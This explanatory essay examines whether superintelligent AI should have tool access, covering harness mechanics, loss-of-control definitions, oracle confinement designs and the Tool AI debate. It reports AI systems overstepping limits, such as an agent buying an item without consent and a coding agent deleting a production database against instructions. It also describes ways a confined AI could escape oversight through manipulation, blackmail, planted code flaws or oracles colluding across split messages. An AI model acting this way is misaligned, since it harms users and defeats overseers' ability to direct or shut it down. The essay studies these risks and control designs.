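# Should superintelligent AI be given access to tools? How tool access affects the risk of losing control

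## What tools are and what losing control means

AI developers use the word "tool" for anything outside an AI model that the model can use to get information or change something. A web browser, a code interpreter, an email account, a bank account and a laboratory robot can all be tools. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. No one has shown that such a system exists. What access it should have is already a practical question, because developers keep giving more tools to today's weaker systems, and someone would have to decide whether and where to stop.

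People disagree about the answer because the access that makes an AI useful also lets it do harm. An AI with an email account can use it to organise a conference or to defraud the people who planned to attend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says policymakers face a version of this trade-off, in which keeping AI out of critical settings gives up some of its benefits, while letting it in raises the risk if safeguards prove inadequate. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access, since every restriction also limits what the system can do for its owner.

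### One tool call, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Everything else depends on the harness, the software around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains this arrangement to its customers in *How tool use works*. Suppose a user asks for the latest news about the Mars rover, an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

1. The harness sends the model the question together with a list of the available tools, including one for web search.
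2. The model produces text. It can answer at once, or it can write a structured request that names the search tool and gives a query.
3. The harness recognises the request and runs the search.
4. The harness adds the results to the conversation, usually as text.
5. The model continues from the longer conversation. It may write another request, which starts the loop again, or it may write an answer for the user.

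Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". If nobody has connected it to a harness, its request to delete a file is only text, and the file isn't deleted. Apart from what readers do with its words, the model can affect the world only through step 3, where people can log a request, refuse it, or make the harness wait for someone's approval.

Who controls that point depends on the tool. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, whereas a command-line tool or a text editor runs inside the customer's application. The harness is also software, so if one of the tools can edit files on the computer where the harness runs, the model may be able to change the harness that is supposed to check its requests.

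A model and its harness form an agent when the model repeats this loop many times toward a goal, choosing each step itself. In an international statement of AI safety research priorities drawn up in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect their surroundings.

### Tools that read, analyse and act

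Tools vary widely in what they let a model do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Stein distinguishes between tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general ones. The examples below are Stein's.

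| | Reads | Analyses | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for event tickets | Work through a biomedical research question | Send cryptocurrency |
| General | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse click |

The bottom right-hand cell matters most for control. A tool that operates a computer can do whatever the computer's software can do, whereas a tool for sending cryptocurrency does one thing, and its owner can cap the amount. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, traces a progression from fixed function calls to running code, then to control of the screen, mouse and keyboard, and on to robots. Screen control works on programs whose makers never built a connection for AI, but it is slower, more brittle and more exposed to hostile instructions.

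Open-ended tools give a model access to further tools. With a command line, a model can write and run programs, creating tools that nobody listed. With a browser, it can reach any service that has a website. A list of tools may therefore reveal little about what a model can access. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can get at a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the login details, or through a code tool if it has the right access token. Removing only the Drive tool would leave the other two routes open.

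Reading tools carry their own risk because a web page may contain hidden instructions addressed to the AI, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Stein points out that an agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter such instructions. The agent can carry them out only if it also has tools to act.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, though everyday talk of "access" covers both. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is technically available to an AI system. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. For example, an AI may be able to reach a social media site and read the posts there without having permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it can't use the permission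 until someone connects it.

How a permission is enforced makes a large difference. If a harness rejects every request to publish, the model cannot publish through it. If a developer only instructs or trains the model not to publish, the model still can, and the developer relies on it to comply. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before purchases and other irreversible steps. In a case that Stix and colleagues cite, a user asked Operator only to find the cheapest option for an item, and it bought the item without asking. It could do this because it had a means of paying and the consent rule was enforced only through training.

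An AI system can also use the same tools with more or less supervision. A coding agent such as Claude Code can stop for approval at each step, or its user can switch the approvals off. Stein therefore treats autonomy as a matter of how people configure a system, separate from which tools it has.

### How much control has to be lost

Published definitions of loss of control differ over how hard control must be to regain. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which no one controls the AI systems and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The 2025 edition of their report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left unclear whether a situation that people could reverse at extreme cost would count. The new definition includes such situations.

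The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The loss doesn't have to last, because the Code treats being hard to reverse as a contributor to systemic risk and not a requirement. The Code also names access to tools as a possible source of such risks, and lists it separately from a model's ability to use tools.

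The European wording, read literally, covers failures that have already happened, since a user whose agent buys something without being asked has failed to direct it reliably. Stix and colleagues think the drafters meant something narrower, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading is reasonable given the whole document, though the definition alone does not require it.

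Other researchers define loss of control in terms of human oversight or human aims. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as human oversight no longer adequately constraining an autonomous AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of something they depend on, such as the food supply, just because AI disrupts it, even if no AI takes control of it and the systems involved are far below superintelligence. The narrower sense, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, fits the question of tools better because it concerns the system that would be given them.

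Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

**Deviation** causes some harm and is easy to contain. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control, though they say some may be early warnings of it.

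**Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can contain it, though doing so may require large sacrifices. In one published scenario, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.

**Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

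Deviation becomes bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The scheme is less exact than that figure suggests. Stix and colleagues plot severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they use the same damage estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a severe disaster that was quickly stopped. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive in a dystopia or at the margins of a world they no longer run.

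### Why another tool never shrinks what a system can do

The basic argument for caution about tools is short enough to write in symbols. Let T be the set of tools that a system has, and let R(T) be the set of outcomes that it can bring about with them. Now add a tool t and change nothing else. The system can ignore t and do exactly what it could do before, so every outcome in R(T) is still within reach:

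R(T) ⊆ R(T ∪ {t})

If nothing else changes, giving a system another tool either enlarges the set of outcomes it can bring about or leaves it the same. In practice, something else may change, because people who hand over a powerful tool may watch the system more closely and so prevent outcomes that used to be possible. "Can" here means that an outcome is possible, not that the system is good at bringing it about. A model may well perform worse with fifty tools to choose from than with five.

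How much a new tool expands R(T) depends on what is already in T. If an agent already has a browser and the user's password, a dedicated Google Drive tool may add almost nothing. Other tools add more together than they do separately. If an agent has one tool for reading confidential files and another for sending email, R(T) includes leaking those files, which the agent couldn't do with either tool alone. Reviewers who approve tools one at a time can miss this.

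R(T) also depends on the model. A more capable model finds uses for the same tools that a weaker one would miss, so a superintelligence would have a larger R(T) for almost any T. People would also be less able to say what R(T) contained. Under Apollo Research's procedure for granting access, reviewers should consider every action that an affordance could enable, which is hard when the system knows more about the affordance than they do.

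### Why more reach is not the same as more risk

A larger R(T) does not by itself make a system more dangerous. Stein says as much about agents: a large range of possible actions "does not itself constitute harm". Surgeons can do more damage with a scalpel than without one, and hospitals issue scalpels anyway. Risk depends on how likely each outcome is and on how much harm is left once people have repaired what they can:

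Risk(T) = sum over every outcome o in R(T) of P(o) × H(o)

Here P(o) is the probability that the system brings the outcome about, and H(o) is the harm that remains after repair. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control that closely fit this expression. Capabilities and the deployment environment, which includes access and permissions, determine R(T). Propensity, the system's inclination to use its capabilities harmfully, drives P.

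Whether damage can be repaired can matter more than any other factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent deletes a company's database once in every 10,000 tasks. If the company can restore a backup for 5,000 dollars, the expected loss is 50 cents a task. If the same agent, with the same tools and error rate, deletes a database that has no backup and the loss comes to 50 million dollars, the expected loss is 5,000 dollars a task.

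A new tool can even lower the risk, by making bad outcomes less likely and good ones more likely. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe how developers connect a model to an external database so that it can look facts up, which makes false answers less common. An AI that advises a doctor is probably safer with a drug reference than without one, even though the reference enlarges R(T).

This reasoning works well when people can measure a system's behaviour and reverse its mistakes. Both would be harder with a superintelligence. Estimates of P come largely from tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. H depends on how well people can step in afterwards. Loss of control differs from the other entries in the sum because, once it happens, people can no longer repair whatever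 the system does next.

Someone who distrusts every estimate of P can look only at the worst outcome in R(T). For any fixed set of harms, adding a tool can only leave that outcome unchanged or make it worse. Much of the disagreement over tools is about which calculation to trust, because expected harm often favours granting a useful tool to a well-tested system, but the worst case never favours granting any tool.

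Even on the worst-case view, the danger is not zero when T is empty. A model without tools still produces text that people read and act on. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions. The outcomes that a sufficiently persuasive system can reach without tools therefore include being given tools.

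## An AI that only answers questions: the oracle proposal

The strictest policy on tools is to give a superintelligence none. Its developers would confine it to a computer with no outside connections and let it only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses several ways of controlling an oracle and finds that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with AI systems that carry out commands or pursue long-term goals on their own.

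### The case for an oracle

An oracle has fewer ways to do harm because it can't send email, move money or run a program on someone else's computer. A person has to read each answer and decide what to do with it, which leaves time to get a second opinion or try the idea on a small scale. If a city asks an oracle to design a bridge, engineers can check the drawings before construction starts, whereas an AI with construction robots might start building before anyone has checked them. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises a similar point, that owners who plan to tightly confine an AI that can act may do better to deny it that access and ask it for blueprints instead.

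Bostrom adds that even an untrustworthy oracle could help with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. If an oracle gives the factors of a 300-digit number, anyone can multiply them to see whether they are right. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof.

All of this assumes that the oracle can affect the outside world only through its answers. Bostrom recounts an experiment in which an evolutionary search, a program that repeatedly varies and tests designs, had to produce an oscillating circuit without a capacitor, a part that normally seems indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The search found this design without being given a radio or having any understanding of radio, so a superintelligence might well find physical channels that its builders had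 overlooked.

### How an answer can act through its reader

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set the physical problem aside and assume a perfect box. They argue that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. It might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or blackmail the people in charge. It might also give answers that look harmless but change events in ways that eventually lead to its release. The AI doesn't need to persuade anyone if a wrong answer is enough. Suppose a company asks for a program to manage its warehouses, and the oracle supplies one with a flaw that no reviewer notices. Once the company installs the program, flawed code written by the oracle is running on a connected computer.

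The reader in these cases does the job of a harness. The oracle produces text, a person does something because of it, and the person's next question tells the oracle the result. A careful reader is a better safeguard than software that runs every request, but care only helps with what the reader can understand. Grace makes this point about AI systems that describe their plans before acting. A large plan has too many consequences to list, so the AI has to choose which to mention, and people may never notice a ruinous detail that it leaves out. An oracle's long answers would have the same problem.

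Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI in two text-only games in 2002 and persuaded both human gatekeepers to release it. He won one of three later games played for higher stakes. The players kept the conversations secret. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured confinement and couldn't imagine being persuaded, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a further doubt by noting that prison guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are.

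An oracle that could manipulate people might not try to. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, contrary to what proponents of oracles often suppose, because to find a good answer it must choose what to learn and how to search an enormous space of possible replies. This is a reason to expect an oracle to direct its own thinking, but it does not show that the oracle would try to influence its readers, since a system could pursue accuracy without regard to what anyone does with its answers.

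However, pursuing accuracy can itself lead an oracle to manipulate people, even if it has no wish to escape and tells no lies. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how this happens when developers build an oracle to give the answer most likely to come true. If asked whether a bank will fail, such an oracle could say yes in alarming terms. Depositors would then withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail and making the prediction correct.

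### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed two oracles to remove these incentives. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and acts to maximise its reward, a numerical score. They also assume that at least one possible answer would get it released and that release brings the highest reward available, so an ordinary oracle would give an answer that frees it.

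An oracle's owners could switch it off for good before anyone read its answer. This would remove its incentive to manipulate them, but also its incentive to answer correctly. The *counterfactual oracle* removes only the incentive to manipulate, by making the score depend on a rare random event, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.

1. People ask about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle gives an answer, o.
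2. In most cases no erasure happens. The system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
3. In a small share of cases an erasure happens. The system hides the answer from everyone, waits until the true value of F is known, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The oracle has to settle on one answer that will serve in either case. Since nothing it writes can earn a reward when people read it, the only way to do well is to be accurate when they don't. The reward is:

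Reward = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule whose expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the true expected value. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Under that rule, the oracle's expected score in an erasure splits into two parts:

Expected score = −(variance of F when nobody reads o) − (mean of F when nobody reads o − o)²

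The oracle cannot change the first part, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on F. The second part reaches its best value, zero, when o equals the mean of F in a world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle reports that mean. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by drawing the causal links. The actual state of the world no longer influences the oracle's reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence that world.

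Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea with 26 fictional companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if no forecast were published. When people read the oracle's forecast, investors and customers reacted in ways that partly confirmed it. A company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

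An oracle rewarded for matching the outcome after its prediction is published would do best to predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it would raise the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, the profit if nobody reads its prediction. In the experiment, a small neural network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error did not fall to zero in cases where people read the prediction, because it was still predicting what would happen if they hadn't.

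A network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons could not have manipulated anybody, so the experiment shows only how the two kinds of answer differ. The claim about superintelligence comes from the argument about rewards, which holds only if the automated scorer is impossible to manipulate and the oracle actually pursues the reward that its designers wrote down. If training left it with some other goal, such as getting out, a reward of zero for the answers that people read would not restrain it. In terms of R(T), every harmful message that the oracle could write remains within its reach, and the design makes those messages less probable only while both conditions hold.

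It also requires real erasures, and each time one happens, people must do without the answer, however badly they need it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people act on the second one's reply. The oracle also gets feedback only from erasures. If one question in 100 led to an erasure, for example, collecting 1,000 scored answers would take about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the world model the AI uses for planning. Its users would not lose any real answers, but they would depend on the AI actually planning with that model.

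### Choosing from a fixed list

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick its answer from a list drawn up by its owners, who leave out anything that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". Restricting the answers removes outcomes from R(T), so it gives some protection even if nobody knows the oracle's goals.

Information theory offers a way to measure in bits how tight such a limit is. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among n such options carries log₂ n bits.

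- An answer from a list of 4 carries 2 bits, since 2² = 4.
- An answer from a list of 1,024 carries 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
- A 500-word essay carries thousands. If the writer could choose each word freely from 1,024, the essay would carry 500 × 10 = 5,000 bits. Grammar and sense rule out most combinations, which lowers the figure, but it stays in the thousands.

The difference matters because people can check a small set of possible answers beforehand. A committee could consider the consequences of all 4 answers in a morning and of all 1,024 in a few weeks. The number of possible 5,000-bit messages has more than 1,500 digits, so nobody can review them all in advance. The readers of an essay therefore have to judge it while it is already influencing them.

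Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They don't say what that length is, and the estimate would be least reliable for the system that most needs it. Even a one-bit answer can start a war if a government has resolved to launch its missiles whenever an oracle reports an incoming attack. A cap on message length limits how much the oracle can add to people's existing plans, so its owners also need to examine what they have committed to doing in response to each answer.

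Short answers can add up to a long message. An oracle that gives one 10-bit answer a day releases as much information in 500 days as a 5,000-bit essay. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle maximise only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might spread a dangerous message across many answers that each look safe.

Using several oracles does not avoid the limit on message length. Suppose the owners trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem with this if the owners can verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the other. But if the owners can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message frees them. Even though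 each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe, nobody has checked the 1,024 ways to combine two of them.

The low-bandwidth oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer and acted on it, so its predictions can again be self-fulfilling. Suppose the list names four companies and the implied question is which company's shares will do best next week. The reward is 1 if the chosen company ranks first, 2/3 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third and 0 if last. If investors follow the oracle, naming a company may push it to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The worst questions are those in which naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

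### What each restriction costs

The two designs fail on different questions. Neither could replace a general adviser.

| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What disaster will strike next year if nobody prepares? | Suitable, if an automated system can recognise the outcome | Poor, since preparing changes the outcome |
| Will this medical treatment work? | Only if someone runs the trial even when an erasure hides the answer | Suitable, if the answer doesn't influence the trial |
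| Which of these four research projects should we fund? | Difficult, because nobody follows the advice when it counts for reward | Suitable, with a second project for comparison |
| How do we build a better engine? | Only if an automated system can test designs that nobody has seen | Unsuitable, because a design takes far more than a few bits |

The counterfactual oracle is best suited to warnings. People ask about a coming disaster in order to prevent it, so a useful warning turns out false because they listened. An oracle rewarded for being right after they listened would have an incentive to predict only disasters that they couldn't prevent. The counterfactual oracle has no such incentive. It can also answer at any length, so one reply can cover many quantities. Its limitation is that someone has to specify each question so exactly that a machine can score the answer without human help.

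The low-bandwidth oracle is better at questions of judgement. In the research example, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the project the oracle picks and one chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, because a sufficiently capable oracle could work out what its owners will appreciate even if they can't define it in advance. The oracle can tell its owners which project to back, but its answer is too short to explain why.

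Much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence belongs in the table's last row. New drugs, machines and software need long answers, and people usually have to read those answers and build what they describe to find out whether it works. A low-bandwidth oracle can still help with a large problem if its owners can break the problem into small parts and verify each one before going on to the next. That can be slow, and the owners have to break the problem down themselves, which may be the part they most wanted help with.

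### Whether an owner would leave it disconnected

An ordinary oracle, with no limit on its answers, is easy to turn into an agent. Suppose a programmer asks one which command to type next, pastes the answer into a terminal, and pastes the result back as the next question. The programmer then writes a short script to do the pasting. This script is a harness, and it makes the oracle part of an agent without changing the model. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom accepts that each type of AI could more or less emulate the others, so an oracle is ultimately no less capable than an AI that acts.

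Owners would have strong reasons to write that script. Grace notes that human oversight can be prohibitively slow if a person has to understand every decision, and that its costs may leave supervised systems unable to compete with more autonomous ones. The problem is worse when the oversight exists mainly to prevent improbable disasters, because the oracle's owner puts up with the delay every day and on almost all days sees no benefit. The same pressure applies to Holden Karnofsky's Tool AI, which would work out options and leave people to carry them out.

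Defenders of oracles can reply that this objection applies to every restriction on AI. An owner who would connect an oracle to tools for profit would presumably have built an agent if no one had insisted on an oracle. On this view, the temptation is a reason to require several people to approve the decision, or to regulate it by law, so that no single owner can connect the oracle alone. This is a good answer if someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway. It is weaker against people who would rather nobody built one, because building the oracle creates the capability, and a single lapse is then enough to release it.

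The two restricted designs are also somewhat harder to turn into agents. An owner who wanted a low-bandwidth oracle to write commands would first have to remove the limit on its output, a deliberate step that colleagues or inspectors could notice. A counterfactual oracle would make a poor agent because its reward never depends on what happens after someone runs its commands. Both obstacles last only as long as the owner keeps the design, and the limits that make it safe also make a less restricted competitor attractive.

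Disconnecting an oracle doesn't protect anyone from its operator, either. Bostrom warns that an oracle working as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the operator might be corrupt or unwise. An AI that acted on well-chosen values of its own would offer some protection against such a person, whereas an oracle answers whoever is asking. Bostrom therefore doesn't rank the oracle as simply the safest type of AI, even though it allows extra methods of control.

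A more modest defence of the oracle proposal is that the restriction could be temporary. The owners would keep the oracle disconnected from tools while they used it to study how to build an AI that could safely have them. A temporary rule is easier to keep than a permanent one, and the benefit of waiting is clear. But the oracle's answers would be long, technical and hard to test, and a subtle error in them would be built into the AI that was given tools.

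## An AI that advises but does not act: Karnofsky's proposal and the market since

The two restricted oracles are defences against an AI that would escape if it could, but programmers may be able to avoid building such an AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a research group that studied how to give a superintelligence goals that are good for people. He thought the institute had overlooked what he called Tool AI, which works like a map service, finding and displaying good options but leaving people to act. The "tool" here is the AI itself, not something the AI uses.

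### One calculation, two endings

Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of the essay, describes an adviser and an agent as programs that share their first step and differ in the second:

1. Both calculate which action A would make some quantity P as large as possible, given a data set D.
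2. The adviser summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of A and other actions that score well. The agent carries out A.

An adviser of this kind needs no action tools, because its programmers never write the instruction to execute anything. Karnofsky thinks they can omit that instruction whenever the calculation is separate from executing the result, as he believes it is in nearly all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidates with a score for each.

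Karnofsky distinguished this adviser, which has no goals, from an oracle, which he took to be an agent that has goals but is locked in a box. The adviser might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, since neither step tells the program to maximise anything in the world. It could also show its reasoning, and researchers could use it to work out how to make an agent safe.

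Good advice may require new information, but collecting information is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky proposed treating D as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe requests that the program could make by itself. For anything more, the program would request the data and give its reasons, and people would decide. Once a kind of request had proved harmless, the programmers could stop reviewing it, so the program's access would grow gradually.

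### What chooses the explanation

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He accepted that an adviser might be the best design, but he argued that it sounds simple and safe only when described in English, and that both steps hide difficulties.

Karnofsky had sketched the first step as a loop that scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky points out that even Google Maps doesn't do that, because there are too many routes. A route planner needs shortcuts to decide which routes to examine, and its answer depends partly on those shortcuts. Harder problems need much cleverer ones. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new algorithms to do it. An AI that planned better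 than people would have to invent new algorithms too, which means doing original research and writing its own programs before it gave any advice.

The adviser's first step would therefore already contain much of what people fear in an agent. A planner that writes programs needs somewhere to run them, so the adviser would probably have a code interpreter, one of the open-ended tools that lead to other tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen warns that an intelligent planning process might discover, while working out how to plan, that it could do better by gaining resources or influence, and act on the discovery. Gwern thought this was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

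The second step is no easier. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an adviser recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, biologists can't tell from the sequence whether it would work. They could make the protein and test it, but many other plans can't be tested on a small scale first. The designers might require explanations that people can understand, but the program would then need a criterion for choosing among them.

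Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader to show how such a criterion can fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A program that favours accurate predictions replies that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead favours whatever explanation leads to the best outcome by its own measure, it may tell people something false to get them to act. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any one of these failures is certain.

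Karnofsky could reply that a map service doesn't choose its explanation based on how it will affect the driver. It follows a fixed rule and draws every road on the route. That works because the driver already knows what a road is and can take in the whole route at once. Nobody can take in a plan with a million steps that way, so a program explaining one has to leave out most of the steps. An oracle's long answers have the same problem.

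### Plans that have to win approval

Armstrong, who helped design the two restricted oracles, considered a superintelligent adviser in *Tools versus agents*. He assumed it had no objectives except those people gave it. Suppose they ask it to prevent human suffering, and the highest-scoring plan is to kill everyone. An agent would carry out the plan, but the adviser would only list it, and people would reject it. The designers would also learn that the program had misunderstood them, which Armstrong considers very worthwhile information.

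He doubts that the list would be easy to read. A superintelligence's plan might have people run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician, without it being obvious what these steps would lead to. The reviewers would depend on the summary, so nearly all the difficulty would lie in writing good summaries. They couldn't get good ones by comparing summaries and picking the better ones, because they wouldn't know what the plans would really do. Armstrong thinks they could at best train the program on toy problems and make spot checks.

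He also argues that the adviser's plans must appeal to the people who approve them. A plan to kill a list of people one by one would fail, because after the first deaths everyone else would stop cooperating. A plan that depends on people to carry it out can succeed only if they never want to stop it, or can't stop it by the time they do. A search for plans that work would favour such plans whether or not they are good for anyone.

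The strength of this argument depends on what the program calculates. A comment on Karnofsky's reprinted objection distinguishes what would happen if people carried out a plan from what would happen if the program displayed it, two quantities that are easy to confuse. The invented figures below show how they can differ.

| Plan | Lives saved if people carry it out | Chance that people approve it | Expected lives saved by displaying it |
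|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Attractive | 400 | 90% | 360 |

If the program scores plans by what happens when people carry them out, the unwelcome plan ranks first, whatever its chance of approval. If it scores them by what happens when it displays them, the attractive plan ranks first, and any wording that makes approval more likely raises the score. Armstrong's argument applies to the second method, whereas Karnofsky's description of his adviser fits the first. The first is harder to program than it looks, because the program must work out what would follow from a decision that it expects people not to make. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* noted that the second may also have an advantage, because a program that takes its reviewers' judgement into account would give low scores to plans they would obviously reject.

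Armstrong's later post *Tools want to become agents* (2014) makes an argument that applies to both calculations. A good plan uses its owner's resources well, and the AI is one of the most useful of those resources. The best way to cure a disease or run a company may well be to put the AI in charge. That plan would work if people carried it out, so even a program that ignores approval would rank it highly, and it could recommend that people give it tools without having any wish for power.

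Owners can forbid recommendations of that kind, and could easily enforce the rule if the recommendations were always explicit, but Armstrong expects subtler ones. Almost any plan will run better if the AI supervises it, so the highest-scoring plans will tend to bring people back for more instructions. The owners might end up carrying out a series of the AI's commands without ever deciding to build an agent.

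Armstrong concludes that the adviser is only slightly safer than an agent and that an oracle is a more sensible compromise. One commenter suspected that Karnofsky meant something weaker and more transparent than the system Armstrong attacked. That probably explains much of the disagreement. Karnofsky's case is strong for software whose proposals a user can understand, but a superintelligence would often make proposals that no user could understand.

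### Why owners might prefer an AI that acts

Even if an AI that only advises is safe, it might lose out to AIs that act. Gwern argues that AIs that act will earn more and learn better.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. Let h be the share of the time that a person spends checking and approving, and suppose that the AI's part of the work becomes s times faster:

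Speed-up of the whole task = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed, however fast the software becomes. Similarly, if a job takes ten minutes, one of which is human review, and the AI becomes nine times faster, its nine minutes shrink to one and the whole job takes two. Review then takes up half the time instead of a tenth. Each time the AI gets faster, human review becomes a larger share of the total time, and this effect would be greater with a superintelligence than with any system so far.

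Human review can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing through human errors, including slips of the mouse. However, removing people is easier to justify in chess, because a bad move can only lose the game. An owner has more reason to accept the delay of human review where an error could cause a disaster, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from it.

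Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software acts without consulting anyone, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix, because human advice wouldn't be worth the trouble. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation for why AI companies build agents. Karnofsky had also considered developers who might launch a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals. He thought they would be ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore any theory of safe goals as well, so the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch, which means his proposal needs someone to enforce it.

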